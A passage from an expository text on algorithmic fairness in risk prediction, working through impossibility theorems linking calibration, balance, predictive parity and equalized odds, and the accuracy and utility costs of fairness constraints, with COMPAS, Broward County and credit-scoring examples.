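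With a tolerance of 1%, $f$ is 0.105. The base rates in the running example differ by more than this (0.2), so a score that met all three conditions to within 1% would have to give reoffenders an average of almost 0.9. But with a tolerance of only 3%, $f$ exceeds 0.2, and the theorem no longer restricts a score for these two groups.

Matsui Smola and Smola derive a sharper relation, which does not involve a square root. For a score calibrated within groups, with subscripts for the groups,

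$$(p_1-p_2)\,\bigl(x_1 + 1 - y_1\bigr) = p_2\,(y_1-y_2) + (1-p_2)\,(x_1-x_2).$$

The bracket on the left adds group 1's two errors, which are the average score of its negatives and 1 minus the average score of its positives. The right side is a weighted average of the two violations of balance. In the example, the left side is 0.2 × 0.76 = 0.152, and the right side is 0.3 × 0.187 + 0.7 × 0.137 = 0.152. To bring both violations down to 0.01, the court would need a score whose two errors for group 1 add up to at most 0.05, instead of 0.76.

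### Predictive values and error rates

Chouldechova proved the corresponding conflict for decisions, and the proof takes two lines. In a group of $N$ people, the court correctly detains $Np(1-\mathrm{FNR})$ of them and wrongly detains $N(1-p)\mathrm{FPR}$. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of wrong to correct detentions is $(1-\mathrm{PPV})/\mathrm{PPV}$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR}).$$

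This gives a false-positive rate of 1 × 0.429 × 0.84 = 36% in group 1 and 0.429 × 0.429 × 0.467 = 8.6% in group 2. If two groups have the same PPV and the same false-negative rate, the last two factors are the same for both, so the ratio of their false-positive rates must equal the ratio of their base-rate odds, which is 7 to 3 for these two groups.

The identity also shows how much of the COMPAS disparity followed from the base rates. In ProPublica's counts, the false-positive rate was 1.91 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. This ratio is the product of three factors, the first of which is the ratio of the base-rate odds, 1.63. The second is 1.38, because 72% of Black reoffenders had a medium or high score, compared with 52% of white reoffenders. The third is 0.85, because the PPV was slightly higher for Black defendants. A tool with equal PPVs and equal false-negative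 rates would still have had a false-positive rate 1.63 times as high for Black defendants.

Chouldechova calls the disparities that ProPublica reported a direct consequence of using a tool with predictive parity (equal PPVs) on groups with different base rates. She is right that these conditions made some disparity unavoidable, but they did not determine its size or form. A tool with equal PPVs could also have had equal false-positive rates, but only by flagging a larger share of white reoffenders than of Black ones.

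It can also equalize the false-negative rates and let the false-positive rates differ, as *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out. In the running example, the court could detain all 20 high scorers in group 2 and five of every nine high scorers in group 1, about 33 people. Both PPVs would be 70%, and the court would detain 47% of reoffenders in each group. The false-positive rates would be 20% in group 1 and 8.6% in group 2, again in the ratio of 7 to 3.

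Chouldechova's paper omits one exception to the conflict. If PPV is 1, the middle factor of the identity is zero, so both false-positive rates are zero regardless of the base rates. Suppose a court could identify 60% of future reoffenders with certainty but had no information about anyone else. It would detain 30 people in group 1 and 18 in group 2. In both groups the PPV would be 100%, the false-positive rate zero and the false-negative rate 40%. The court would still miss 32 reoffenders, so its predictions would be far from perfect. Matsui Smola and Smola state this exception and a perverse one in which the court detains only people who would not have reoffended, so that PPV is zero in both groups.

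The first exception exists only because Chouldechova requires equal PPV but not equal FOR. Among the people this court releases, 29% of group 1 (20 of 70) and 15% of group 2 (12 of 82) reoffend. The reverse happens in the first section's example with base rates of 80% and 20%, where FOR is zero in both groups and the error rates are equal, but the PPVs differ. If both predictive values and both error rates are equal across groups, the outcome can be inferred from the decision with certainty.

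### Demographic parity and equalized odds

The remaining pair needs one more use of the same arithmetic. Write TPR for the true-positive rate, which is one minus the false-negative rate. A group's detention rate is $p \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}$. If equalized odds holds, both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, and subtracting one group's detention rate from the other's gives

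$$q_1 - q_2 = (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,(p_1-p_2).$$

Demographic parity makes the left side zero. If the base rates differ, TPR must then equal FPR, so the court is as likely to detain people who would not reoffend as people who would.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives an example of an invented bank that preselects mortgage applications. Among experienced workers, 33% of applicants would repay on time, compared with 10% among young workers. In each group, the bank preselects 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not, and therefore 30% of the group overall. This satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, but it identifies who would repay no better than random selection. Bargh and colleagues recommend comparing base rates before enforcing demographic parity, which many legal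 frameworks use because it can be checked without knowing any outcomes.

Giving everyone a score of 0.4 satisfies demographic parity and both balance conditions, even when base rates differ. Kleinberg and colleagues overlook this exception when they remark that unequal base rates always make demographic parity inconsistent with the two balance conditions.

The formula also shows that equalized odds can make a rule understate the difference in base rates between groups. In the example with base rates of 80% and 20%, TPR is 100% and FPR is 20%, so the rule flags 84% of one group and 36% of the other. The gap of 48 percentage points is 0.8 times the gap of 60 points in the base rates. *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions* (McNamara, 2019) proves that this happens for every rule that is neither perfect nor useless.

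The same formula holds for average scores if $y-x$ replaces TPR − FPR, and it shows why each pair of criteria conflicts. Calibration requires the gap in average scores to equal the gap in base rates, demographic parity requires it to be zero, and equalized odds requires it to be somewhere in between for any informative but imperfect score.

An ordinary statistical model tends to satisfy calibration rather than balance. McNamara trained a logistic regression on ProPublica's data and tested it on defendants who were not in the training set. It predicted average reoffending rates of 55% for Black defendants and 41% for everyone else, close to the observed 54% and 40%. As the theory requires, the model failed balance. Among people who did not reoffend, the average prediction was 48% for Black defendants and 36% for everyone else, and among those who did, it was 62% and 47%.

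If demographic parity and equalized odds hold only approximately, decisions can still carry some information about outcomes. Matsui Smola and Smola show that TPR − FPR in either group is at most the sum of the gap in detention rates and the larger of the two error-rate gaps, divided by the gap in base rates. If the court in the running example allowed a gap of 5 points in detention rates and 2 points in each error rate, TPR could exceed FPR by at most 35 points. Under the court's actual rule, TPR exceeds FPR by 48 points in group 1 and 38 in group 2.

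The same reasoning applies to fair representation learning, which transforms the data before anyone trains a model on them. It aims to remove information about group membership so thoroughly that every later model treats the groups alike. If the groups' base rates differ and the transformed data satisfy both demographic parity and separation, the data contain no information about the outcome.

### The exceptions in one place

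The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, states that each pair of families of fairness criteria conflicts, and Matsui Smola and Smola specify the exceptions exactly. The table lists these exceptions for groups that have unequal base rates and each contain both positives and negatives.

| Required together | When it is possible |
|---|---|
| Calibration or sufficiency, and demographic parity | Never |
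| Equal PPV, equal FOR and equal shares flagged | Never |
| Equal PPV and equal shares flagged | Possible, but FOR then differs |
| Calibration and balance for both classes | Only with perfect prediction |
| Sufficiency and separation | Only if the score reveals the outcome with certainty |
| Equal PPV and equal error rates | Only if PPV is 1 and there are no false positives, or if the rule flags no positives |
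| Demographic parity and equalized odds | Only if the prediction carries no information about the outcome |

Equal base rates remove every conflict in the table, but they do not guarantee that any of the criteria hold. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* describes equal base rates and perfect prediction as two very different utopias. Courts are not close to either. In ProPublica's data, the base rates differed by 12 percentage points, and about a third of the predictions were wrong.

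### What the proofs take for granted

The proofs hold for any method of producing the score, including human judgment and software. Kleinberg and colleagues describe each person by a list of recorded facts and assume that the true share of positives among people with identical records is known. Real predictors have to estimate that share, but the conflict remains even when it is known. The facts may or may not reveal group membership, and the score may be partly random. The result also extends to more than two groups. More data or a better algorithm can reduce the disparities by reducing errors, but it cannot make the criteria compatible while errors remain.

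The proofs also apply regardless of how the outcomes came about. They start from a table of groups, records and outcomes, so they would apply in the same way to a medical test for a gene that more women than men carry. This generality is a limitation in criminal justice, where the recorded outcome is arrest. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the recorded base rates can differ even if actual offending rates do not. The conflict then holds for criteria computed from arrests, but a court cannot determine from the proofs whether those are the right criteria to compute.

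The proofs assume only two possible outcomes. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) derives a formula for how much disparity must remain, and shows that the conflict can disappear without this assumption. Its counterexample works for any outcome measured on a scale, such as the share of a loan that a borrower repays. Suppose that repayment is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the lender can tell only whether a borrower will be in the upper or lower half. The lender predicts 0.75 for the upper half and 0.25 for the lower. One group makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, and within each half repayment is unrelated to group.

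People with the same prediction then repay the same amount on average in both groups, so the predictions are calibrated. Any two people who repay the same amount are in the same half and get the same prediction, so balance also holds. Yet the groups' average repayments are 0.7 and 0.3, and the predictions are imperfect. The example relies on the predictions jumping by 0.5 at the midpoint, while the outcomes on either side of it are nearly identical. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the conflict returns if the average prediction never changes faster than the outcome and if one group's share of the population only rises, or only falls, as the outcome increases. They describe the first condition as a form of reversion to the mean, which depends on how the modeller trains the predictor.

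### Whether weaker or different demands escape

A natural response is to look for another measure that does not conflict with the others. Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of “fairness”*, examines the number of people flagged divided by the number of positives. This is the ratio that Thorndike proposed for tests in 1971, although Miconi calls it "calibration", in a different sense from the usual one. It measures how harsh a predictor is towards a group as a whole. The ratio can be written as

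$$\frac{q}{p} = \mathrm{TPR} + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

If two groups have the same error rates, a higher base rate makes the last term smaller, so the ratios differ unless there are no false positives. A similar argument, with decision and outcome swapped, shows that equal predictive values also make the ratios differ. Miconi concludes that no two of equal error rates, equal predictive values and equal harshness can hold together if base rates differ and the predictor makes both kinds of mistake. In the running example, where the predictive values are equal, the ratios are 1.2 and 0.67. The pattern is the same for COMPAS, with ratios of 1.14 for Black defendants and 0.88 for white defendants.

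Miconi's theorem concerns whole sets of measures, and a rule can still equalize single measures from different sets across groups. The true-positive rate equals PPV multiplied by the harshness ratio, so a rule that equalizes two of these three quantities also equalizes the third. The court that detains five out of nine high scorers in group 1 has a PPV of 70%, a true-positive rate of 47% and a harshness ratio of 0.67 in both groups. But its false-positive rates differ between the groups, and its false omission rate is 40% in group 1 and 20% in group 2.

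In *Maximal Fairness*, Defrance and De Bie (2023) searched systematically for such combinations among six common measures for yes-or-no decisions, including demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal overall accuracy. They looked for sets of measures that can all hold together, but not if any of the others is added. They found 12 such sets, seven with two measures and five with three, so at most three of the six can hold together.

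Because any fallible predictor fails some reasonable measure of fairness, a critic can always present it as unfair. Miconi warns against the opposite abuse, using the mathematics to excuse every disparity. The theorems show that some disparity must exist, but a particular disparity may be larger than they require or unrelated to base rates.

Another approach keeps the usual families but asks for less than calibration. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, consider a criterion that Eva had proposed two years earlier. Base rate tracking requires the average score to exceed, or fall short of, the base rate by the same amount in every group:

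$$E[S \mid G=1] - p_1 = E[S \mid G=2] - p_2.$$

Every calibrated score satisfies this, since both sides are then zero. But a score can satisfy it without being calibrated. If the court added 0.1 to every score in the running example, the averages would become 0.6 and 0.4, each 0.1 above the group's base rate, but the scores of 0.8 and 0.3 would no longer be correct probabilities. The criterion is meant to let scores differ between groups only as much as the groups actually differ.

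It conflicts with the balance conditions all the same. With $x$ and $y$ as before, a group's average score minus its base rate is $x - p\,(x + 1 - y)$. If $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups, base rate tracking reduces to

$$p_1\,(x+1-y) = p_2\,(x+1-y),$$

so either the base rates are equal or $x+1-y$ is zero, which again means a perfect score. The proof uses calibration nowhere. McNamara had in fact proved the same theorem for two groups in 2019, in the form of a requirement that the predicted gap between the groups equal the observed one.

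Stewart and colleagues add that the conflict also holds if the average score divided by the base rate must be the same in each group. They omit the proof, saying that it resembles the first one, but the claim is false as stated. If every positive gets a score of 0.5 and every negative gets 0, the ratio is 0.5 in both groups and both balance conditions hold, yet the score is not perfect and the base rates can differ. The ratio equals $y + x(1-p)/p$, which is Miconi's formula for scores, and it can be equal across groups with unequal base rates if $x$ is zero. The ratio version therefore has the same exception as equal PPV, and the court that identifies 60% of future reoffenders with certainty satisfies it too. This matters little in practice, because real predictors almost always give some negatives a positive score.

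### Finite lists of criteria

The results so far show that certain criteria cannot hold together. The Pokémon Theorem of Matsui Smola and Smola, named after the slogan "gotta catch 'em all", states that if the groups' data differ at all, a model that satisfies any finite list of criteria violates some other criterion, even when the base rates are equal.

In this theorem, a criterion compares the average of some quantity between the groups. For demographic parity, the quantity is 1 for people whom the model flags and 0 for everyone else. The proof turns each group's data into a vector, using a method that gives different vectors to different distributions. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two groups' vectors. Each criterion corresponds to a direction $v$, and the groups satisfy it exactly when $v$ is perpendicular to $\delta$. If a model satisfies every criterion on the list, then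 $\delta$ is perpendicular to every direction on the list. But $\delta$ is not zero, because the groups' distributions differ, so it is not perpendicular to itself. The criterion that points along $\delta$ is therefore not on the list, and the groups violate it.

In the first section's example, two groups of non-reoffenders had the same average score but very different shares above a cutoff of 0.5. Comparing both the averages and the shares above 0.5 could still miss other differences between the groups.

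This result's relevance to fairness depends on the premise that any difference between the groups' data is potentially unfair, which many people would reject. If one group of defendants is older on average, some criterion is violated even if no court considers age. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether the violated criterion matters depends on the application. They also note that a finite list of criteria is enough for some purposes. If only a limited family of comparisons matters, such as the averages of a dozen recorded facts, checking those twelve averages is enough.

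A short list of criteria can also cover most of the difference. When the criteria were the directions in which the data vary most, two were enough to account for 90% of the squared length of $\delta$ in the COMPAS data, 12 in a dataset of American incomes and 30 in Californian census data.

The theorem leads back to the older conflicts when the list becomes infinite. Requiring equal detention rates at every possible cutoff amounts to demographic parity for the score, and requiring equal error rates at every cutoff amounts to separation. Each can hold by itself, but with unequal base rates any two of the three families conflict as before. The approach to that limit is slow. For a calibrated score that satisfies the best $m$ criteria for separation, the average absolute gap between score and outcome is at most

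$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m+1}\;|p_1-p_2|}.$$

With the base rates of the running example, this bound falls below 1, the largest possible gap, only when the list has more than 24 criteria. Lowering the bound to 0.38, the gap the score already has in group 1, takes 173 criteria.

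## What demographic parity and equalized odds cost, 2016 to 2026

Despite the impossibility proofs, a court can keep a calibrated score and still make decisions that satisfy demographic parity or equalized odds. These decisions usually differ from those that make the best use of the score, so the court loses some utility. Since 2016, researchers have worked out the best decisions under each criterion and estimated the losses, first for credit scores and then for defendants in Broward County.

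### Why one cutoff is best without a fairness constraint

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) measure a court's utility in crimes prevented. Detaining someone who would have reoffended gains 1, and every detention costs $c$, a number between 0 and 1. If a person's risk of reoffending is $r$, detaining them is worth $r - c$ on average, and releasing them is worth 0. Averaged over all defendants, utility is

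$$u(d) = E\bigl[\,d(X)\,(r(X)-c)\,\bigr],$$

where $X$ stands for the recorded facts about a person, $r(X)$ for their risk given those facts, and $d(X)$ for the probability that the court detains them.

No person's term in this average depends on anyone else's, so the court can maximize each one separately. It should detain everyone whose risk is above $c$ and release everyone whose risk is below it, whatever their group. If it used a higher cutoff for one group, it would release some people whose detention would have raised the average.

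Corbett-Davies and Goel derive the same rule from four separate values, which are the benefits $b_{TP}$ and $b_{TN}$ of a correct detention and a correct release, and the costs $c_{FP}$ and $c_{FN}$ of a wrong detention and a wrong release. The best cutoff is then

$$t = \frac{b_{TN}+c_{FP}}{b_{TN}+b_{TP}+c_{FN}+c_{FP}}.$$

This equals the first section's cutoff of $k/(k+1)$ when both benefits are zero, the loss from a missed reoffender is 1 and the loss from a needless detention is $k$. The derivation assumes the court knows each person's true risk and that the four values are the same for everyone.

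### Post-processing and the overlap of ROC curves

A court that wants equalized odds needs a different rule. Hardt and colleagues showed how to find the best such rule for an existing score using only the joint distribution of score, group and outcome, so the court does not have to see the model or the facts used to compute each score.

The method starts from each group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible cutoff. In the running example, group 1's curve has three points: (0, 0) if the court detains no one, (0.36, 0.84) if it detains only the high scorers, and (1, 1) if it detains everyone. Group 2's middle point is (0.086, 0.467). The court can also reach any point on the straight line between two of these points by tossing a weighted coin. If it detained half of group 1's high scorers by lot,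 the false-positive rate would be 0.18 and the true-positive rate 0.42.

The court can reach any point between these lines and the diagonal by using further coin tosses. Decisions on the diagonal are no better than random. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so the court must choose a point where the two areas overlap. The best choice is on the upper edge of the overlap, which follows whichever group's curve is lower. Decisions for either group can therefore be no better than the score allows for the group where it works worse.

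With a finer score, the court would set two cutoffs for each group. It would always detain people above the upper cutoff, never detain people below the lower one, and decide at random for those in between. A single cutoff for each group, with no randomization, would be enough only if the two groups' curves happened to cross at a suitable point. Equalizing only true-positive rates is easier and needs no randomization if the curves are continuous. If the court has only yes-or-no predictions, it must choose four probabilities of detention, one for each prediction in each group, and a linear program finds the best values.

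### The cost in the running example

Releasing someone with a score of 0.7 instead of detaining them lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.4, because release is right 30% of the time and detention 70%. Detaining someone with a score of 0.2 instead of releasing them lowers it by 0.6.

To satisfy demographic parity, the court must close the gap between 60 detentions in group 1 and 20 in group 2. Releasing 40 high scorers from group 1 would mean 16 fewer correct decisions, detaining 40 low scorers from group 2 would mean 24 fewer, and any mixture of the two would fall in between. The first option therefore loses the least accuracy, reducing correct decisions from 152 to 136 out of 200, or 68%.

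For equalized odds, the upper edge of the overlap first follows group 1's curve and then group 2's. If $F$ is the false-positive rate and $T$ the true-positive rate, the relevant lines are

$$T = \tfrac{7}{3}F \quad\text{and}\quad T = \tfrac{5}{12} + \tfrac{7}{12}F.$$

They cross at $F = 5/21$, about 24%, and $T = 5/9$, about 56%, where accuracy is highest. The court reaches this point by releasing about a third of group 1's high scorers, chosen by lot, and detaining a sixth of group 2's low scorers. It then makes 135.9 correct decisions on average.

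| Requirement | Cheapest change to the court's decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 76% |
| Equal true-positive rates | Release 27 high scorers in group 1 | 70.7% |
| Equal false-positive rates | Detain 24 low scorers in group 2 | 68.8% |
| Demographic parity | Release 40 high scorers in group 1 | 68% |
| Equalized odds | Release 20 high scorers in group 1 and detain 13 low scorers in group 2 | 67.9% |

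Releasing everyone would be right 60% of the time, so demographic parity and equalized odds each give up about half of the accuracy that the score adds. Equalized odds lowers accuracy in both groups, from 74% to 66% in group 1 and from 78% to 70% in group 2. The 70% is no better than releasing everyone in group 2.

If only false-positive rates must be equal, the option that loses the least utility is to detain 24 more people from group 2, about 19 of whom would not have reoffended. This removes the disparity ProPublica reported for COMPAS but helps no one in group 1.

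### Profit under each criterion in credit scoring

Hardt and colleagues applied their method to 301,536 credit scores from 2003, with Asian, Black, Hispanic and white borrowers as the groups. They imagined a lender who breaks even on people with an 82% chance of not defaulting. Compared with the highest possible profit, a single cutoff for everyone kept 99.3%, equal true-positive rates 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. (Here a "positive" is someone who does not default.)

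Equalized odds cost much more than equal true-positive rates because the scores were more accurate for white borrowers than for the other groups, and equalized odds prevents the lender from benefiting from that extra accuracy. The single cutoff fell slightly short of 100% because default rates at the same score differed slightly between groups.

These figures illustrate the method better than they estimate a real lender's loss. Hardt and colleagues measured default on any account within about two years, and 18% of people at a common cutoff for prime-rate loans defaulted. The default rate on new loans was much lower, about 2%. They chose the more common outcome because it shows the differences between the criteria more clearly.

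### Violent crime in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues asked how much the same kind of constraint would reduce public safety. They first proved which rules would reduce it least. Under demographic parity, the best rule detains the same share of each group, starting with the riskiest members, so each group has its own cutoff. Separate cutoffs are also best when only false-positive rates must be equal, but the proof is less obvious.

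Suppose a rule detains ten people with a risk of 0.2 while releasing others from the same group with a risk of 0.7. Eight of the ten would not reoffend. If the court released them, it could instead detain about 27 of the high-risk people, of whom about eight would not reoffend. The false-positive rate would stay the same, but the court would detain about 19 reoffenders instead of two. The court can improve any rule in this way until the rule detains everyone above a risk cutoff in each group and no one below it. The proof assumes that risk varies continuously, so that no cutoff splits a large block of people with identical risks.

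Corbett-Davies and colleagues based their estimates on ProPublica's data on Black and white defendants, with arrest for a violent crime within two years as the outcome. Their sample was the 3,377 people who either had such an arrest or had spent at least two years out of custody without one. They trained their own model on every recorded fact except race. It gave a random reoffender a higher score than a random non-reoffender 75% of the time, compared with 73% for COMPAS.

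Every rule in the comparison detained 30% of defendants, roughly the share to whom COMPAS gave a medium or high score. With a single cutoff, the court would have detained 40% of Black and 18% of white defendants. Among people with no later violent arrest, the rates were 32% and 14%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found the best cutoffs under three constraints. The third, conditional demographic parity, required equal detention rates only among people with a similar number of prior convictions. The results are averages over 100 random splits of the data, each using 70% to fit the model and cutoffs and 30% to test them.

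| Constraint | Share of detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false-positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional demographic parity | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here means the single-cutoff rule would have released the person. The increases are relative, so 9% means 109 violent reoffenders for every 100 under the single cutoff. Corbett-Davies and colleagues did not test full equalized odds, which would have increased violent reoffending at least as much as equal false-positive rates alone.

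In the running example, the same design would fix the number of detentions at 80, with 40 in each group. A quarter of the detainees would be low scorers, and the number of reoffenders among released people would rise from 24 to 34, a 42% increase. The loss is larger than in Broward County partly because no one in the example is near the cutoff. Each exchange releases someone with a risk of 0.7 and detains someone with a risk of 0.2, whereas many exchanges among real defendants involve people with more similar risks.

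The sample may contain too many reoffenders, for the reason that Barenstein later found in ProPublica's own analysis.

Separate cutoffs for different races also raise a legal problem. Under them, a court could release a Black defendant and detain a white defendant with the same risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect that US judges would apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test under the Equal Protection Clause, to such a policy.

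### Error rates and the distribution of risk

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also argue that unequal error rates are poor evidence that a court treats groups differently. A court that uses the same cutoff for everyone applies the same standard to everyone. Each group's false-positive rate also depends on how many of its members have risks far above or far below that cutoff, which the court does not control.

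Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate this with a change in policing. Suppose police start arresting members of group 1 for minor drug offences, which brings 100 more defendants to court, each with a risk score of 0.2. The court releases them, and 80 do not reoffend. Group 1's false-positive rate falls from 18 out of 50, or 36%, to 18 out of 130, or 14%, even though the court treats the original defendants as before and 100 more people have been arrested.

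Even if two groups have the same base rate (average risk), a single high cutoff produces more detentions and a higher false-positive rate in the group with more people at the extremes. Economists call this problem infra-marginality and encountered it when they tried to detect discrimination from the results of human decisions.

Corbett-Davies and Goel's analysis of Broward County bears on a claim by Hardt and colleagues that requiring equal error rates encourages decision-makers to collect better data about the groups they predict badly. Their model ranked Black and white defendants about equally well (76% and 75%), despite very different false-positive rates. They then deliberately made the scores for Black defendants worse by giving low-risk and high-risk people the same average score. The false-positive rate for Black defendants fell as their scores became less informative, but it matched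 the rate for white defendants only when the ranking was barely better than chance, at 57%.

This objection is strong against judging a court by false-positive rates alone, but weaker against equalized odds, which also compares true-positive rates. Discarding information about a group lowers that group's ROC curve, so a court that must satisfy equalized odds can never gain utility by doing so.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also claim that equal error rates can harm both groups. If the best cutoff for violent crime is a 25% risk, equalizing false-positive rates in Broward County takes a cutoff of about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The 2018 version of their paper swaps these two cutoffs, as its next sentence makes clear.) The lower cutoff is too strict for white defendants, and the higher one leads to more violent crime in Black communities, because most victims know the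 offender. In the 2023 journal version, they and three co-authors conclude more generally that the usual fairness definitions tend to produce policies that are worse on every goal than some available alternative.

### How far the losses depend on the assumptions

All of these losses depend on the chosen utility, and a different choice can change both their size and which remedy loses the least. Suppose the court in the running example considers a missed reoffender 2.6 times as bad as a needless detention, which puts the cutoff at 0.28. Detaining someone with a score of 0.2 then loses 0.08 of a prevented crime, while releasing someone with a score of 0.7 loses 0.42. To achieve demographic parity with the smallest loss, the court would now detain 40 low scorers from group 2, which gives up about 9% of its gain over releasing everyone, instead of half.

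Detaining all 200 defendants would achieve equalized odds with the smallest loss of utility, 28%. At a ratio of 15 to 1, the court would detain everyone even without a fairness criterion, so neither criterion would reduce utility. A small measured loss therefore does not show that a policy is humane.

The harm of detention may also differ between people. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the example of a defendant who is the sole caretaker of her children. Detaining her probably does more harm than average. If detention is more harmful on average in one group, a higher cutoff for that group can increase utility. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also suggest that courts could reduce the harm from mistakes by replacing detention with community supervision. They call their measure "immediate utility" because the formula leaves out long-term effects. Lending more to a group with little wealth,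 for instance, might lead to a more productive distribution of wealth later.

The measured effect of a fairness constraint also depends on the outcome being predicted. Where arrest records overstate one group's risk, a constraint may reduce agreement with the records without reducing public safety as much. Corbett-Davies and colleagues chose violent crime partly to limit this problem. They cite evidence that the racial distribution of arrests for violent offences matches victims' reports and people's accounts of their own offending. Records of drug offences and other minor crimes are less reliable in this respect.

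The proof that a single cutoff is best also assumes that the score is the true risk. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, and men with the same score more than 60%. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A single cutoff therefore flags women at a lower actual risk than men, and separate cutoffs would improve the decisions. Post-processing is less sensitive to small errors in the score. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score's ROC curves are close to those of the true risk, post-processing produces an equalized-odds rule close to the best possible one.

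*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) compares a standard model, tuned for the highest accuracy, with versions tuned towards demographic parity. Accuracy falls as the gap in selection rates narrows, and the fall appears largest for Black and Hispanic people, the groups that the constraint is meant to protect. The article presents this as an apparent cost and, as its title indicates, holds that such costs are overstated.

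### What remains with perfect information

Better predictions reduce the utility lost to equalized odds, and the loss disappears when the court makes no mistakes. Demographic parity still reduces utility even then. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves a lower bound on the errors of any rule that satisfies demographic parity.

A group's error rate is at least the gap between its base rate $p_g$ and the share $q_g$ that the court detains. If 50 people would reoffend and the court detains 30, it must miss at least 20 of them. Demographic parity makes the detained share the same number $q$ in both groups, so

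$$\mathrm{err}_1 + \mathrm{err}_2 \;\ge\; |p_1 - q| + |q - p_2| \;\ge\; |p_1 - p_2|.$$

In the running example, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points, so at least one group must have an error rate of 10% or more. A court with perfect foresight could reach this minimum by detaining 30 reoffenders from each group, which would miss 20 reoffenders in group 1 and make no mistakes in group 2. Each percentage point of difference the court allows between the groups' detention rates lowers the minimum by one point.

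The bound is of little use for the imperfect scores that courts have. Without any constraint, the court's rule already has error rates of 26% and 22%, a total of 48 points. Demographic parity raises the total to 64, so most of these errors come from the score's limitations. In ProPublica's data, the COMPAS error rates add up to 69 points, while the base rates differ by only 12.

Zhao and Gordon also point out that the bound weights both groups equally, whatever their size. If one group is a small minority, overall accuracy can remain high even when nearly all of the errors affect that group.

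### Why the last part of the gap costs most

A court does not have to remove a disparity completely, and the first steps are usually the cheapest. When a court starts to narrow a gap in detention rates, it can begin with people whose risk is close to the cutoff, for whom detention and release are almost equally good. Later steps affect people further from the cutoff, for whom the decision matters more. (In the running example each step costs the same, because all of group 1's high scorers have the same risk.)

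*Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) measures this effect in simulations where the prediction is a number on a scale. In one experiment, a constraint that removed almost half of the gap between the groups added about a quarter as much mean squared error as full parity did. This ratio is unsurprising because the added error grows with the square of the shift in scores. If the court shifted the scores in the running example by 0.1 in each group to equalize the averages, the mean squared error would rise by $0.1^2 = 0.01$. Shifting them by half as much would close half of the gap and add a quarter as much error, 0.0025.

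Xu (2026) proves a general result for separation in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*. Xu measures utility by mutual information, which is how much a prediction reveals about the outcome. The violation of separation is how much the prediction reveals about group membership among people with the same outcome, and it is zero exactly when separation holds. The frontier is the highest utility available at each level of violation.

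If the decision-maker can choose between predictors at random and reveals which one it used, the frontier is concave, so each further equal reduction in the violation lowers utility by at least as much as the previous one. Randomizing between two predictors is enough to get arbitrarily close to any point on the frontier, much as Hardt and colleagues need only two cutoffs per group.

The proof does not determine how steep the frontier is, and the steepness varied widely between datasets in Xu's experiments. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, utility stayed high until the violation was close to zero and then dropped sharply. On COMPAS and on a dataset of American incomes, the loss of utility was smaller and more even. A lender or court would have to estimate its own frontier to know whether exact equality would sacrifice much more utility than near equality.

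### Losses reported in 2026

*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) also reports a small loss on COMPAS. Its method came within 0.003 of the accuracy of the best method in the comparison and had the smallest or joint smallest gap in error rates. In another test, the method roughly halved the gap in demographic parity, to near zero, and lost about 1% in accuracy compared with the best alternatives. Because that gap was small to begin with, the result provides little evidence of how much accuracy would be lost by removing a large one.

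The broadest of these tests, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026), applied post-processing in eight evaluations from criminal justice, lending, law, health care and other areas. Two of the eight used the same law school data. Narla used ThresholdOptimizer, a tool from the open-source package Fairlearn that sets separate cutoffs for each group, following the approach of Hardt and colleagues.

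The accuracy losses that Narla could compute under demographic parity varied widely, even within one dataset. On the law school data, three models reduced the gap in selection rates by 96% to 97%. Two lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy and the third lost one. On health survey data the losses were between 7 and 13 points. On COMPAS and American census data they were at most 3.5 points, and one COMPAS model became slightly more accurate.

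Part of each loss comes from a change of goal rather than from the fairness constraints, as Narla acknowledges. The original models used their default cutoff, while ThresholdOptimizer chose cutoffs that maximize balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people with and without the outcome. The study did not include an unconstrained model with the same goal for comparison, so these numbers do not isolate the effect of the fairness constraints.

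The small loss on COMPAS also came with incomplete parity in selection rates. Among racial groups with at least 30 people in the test data, the largest gap fell from 39 to 19 percentage points for one model, from 20 to 16 for another and from 36 to 20 for the third. When Narla included smaller groups, two of the three gaps appeared to grow, because the test data contained only seven Asian defendants and one Native American.

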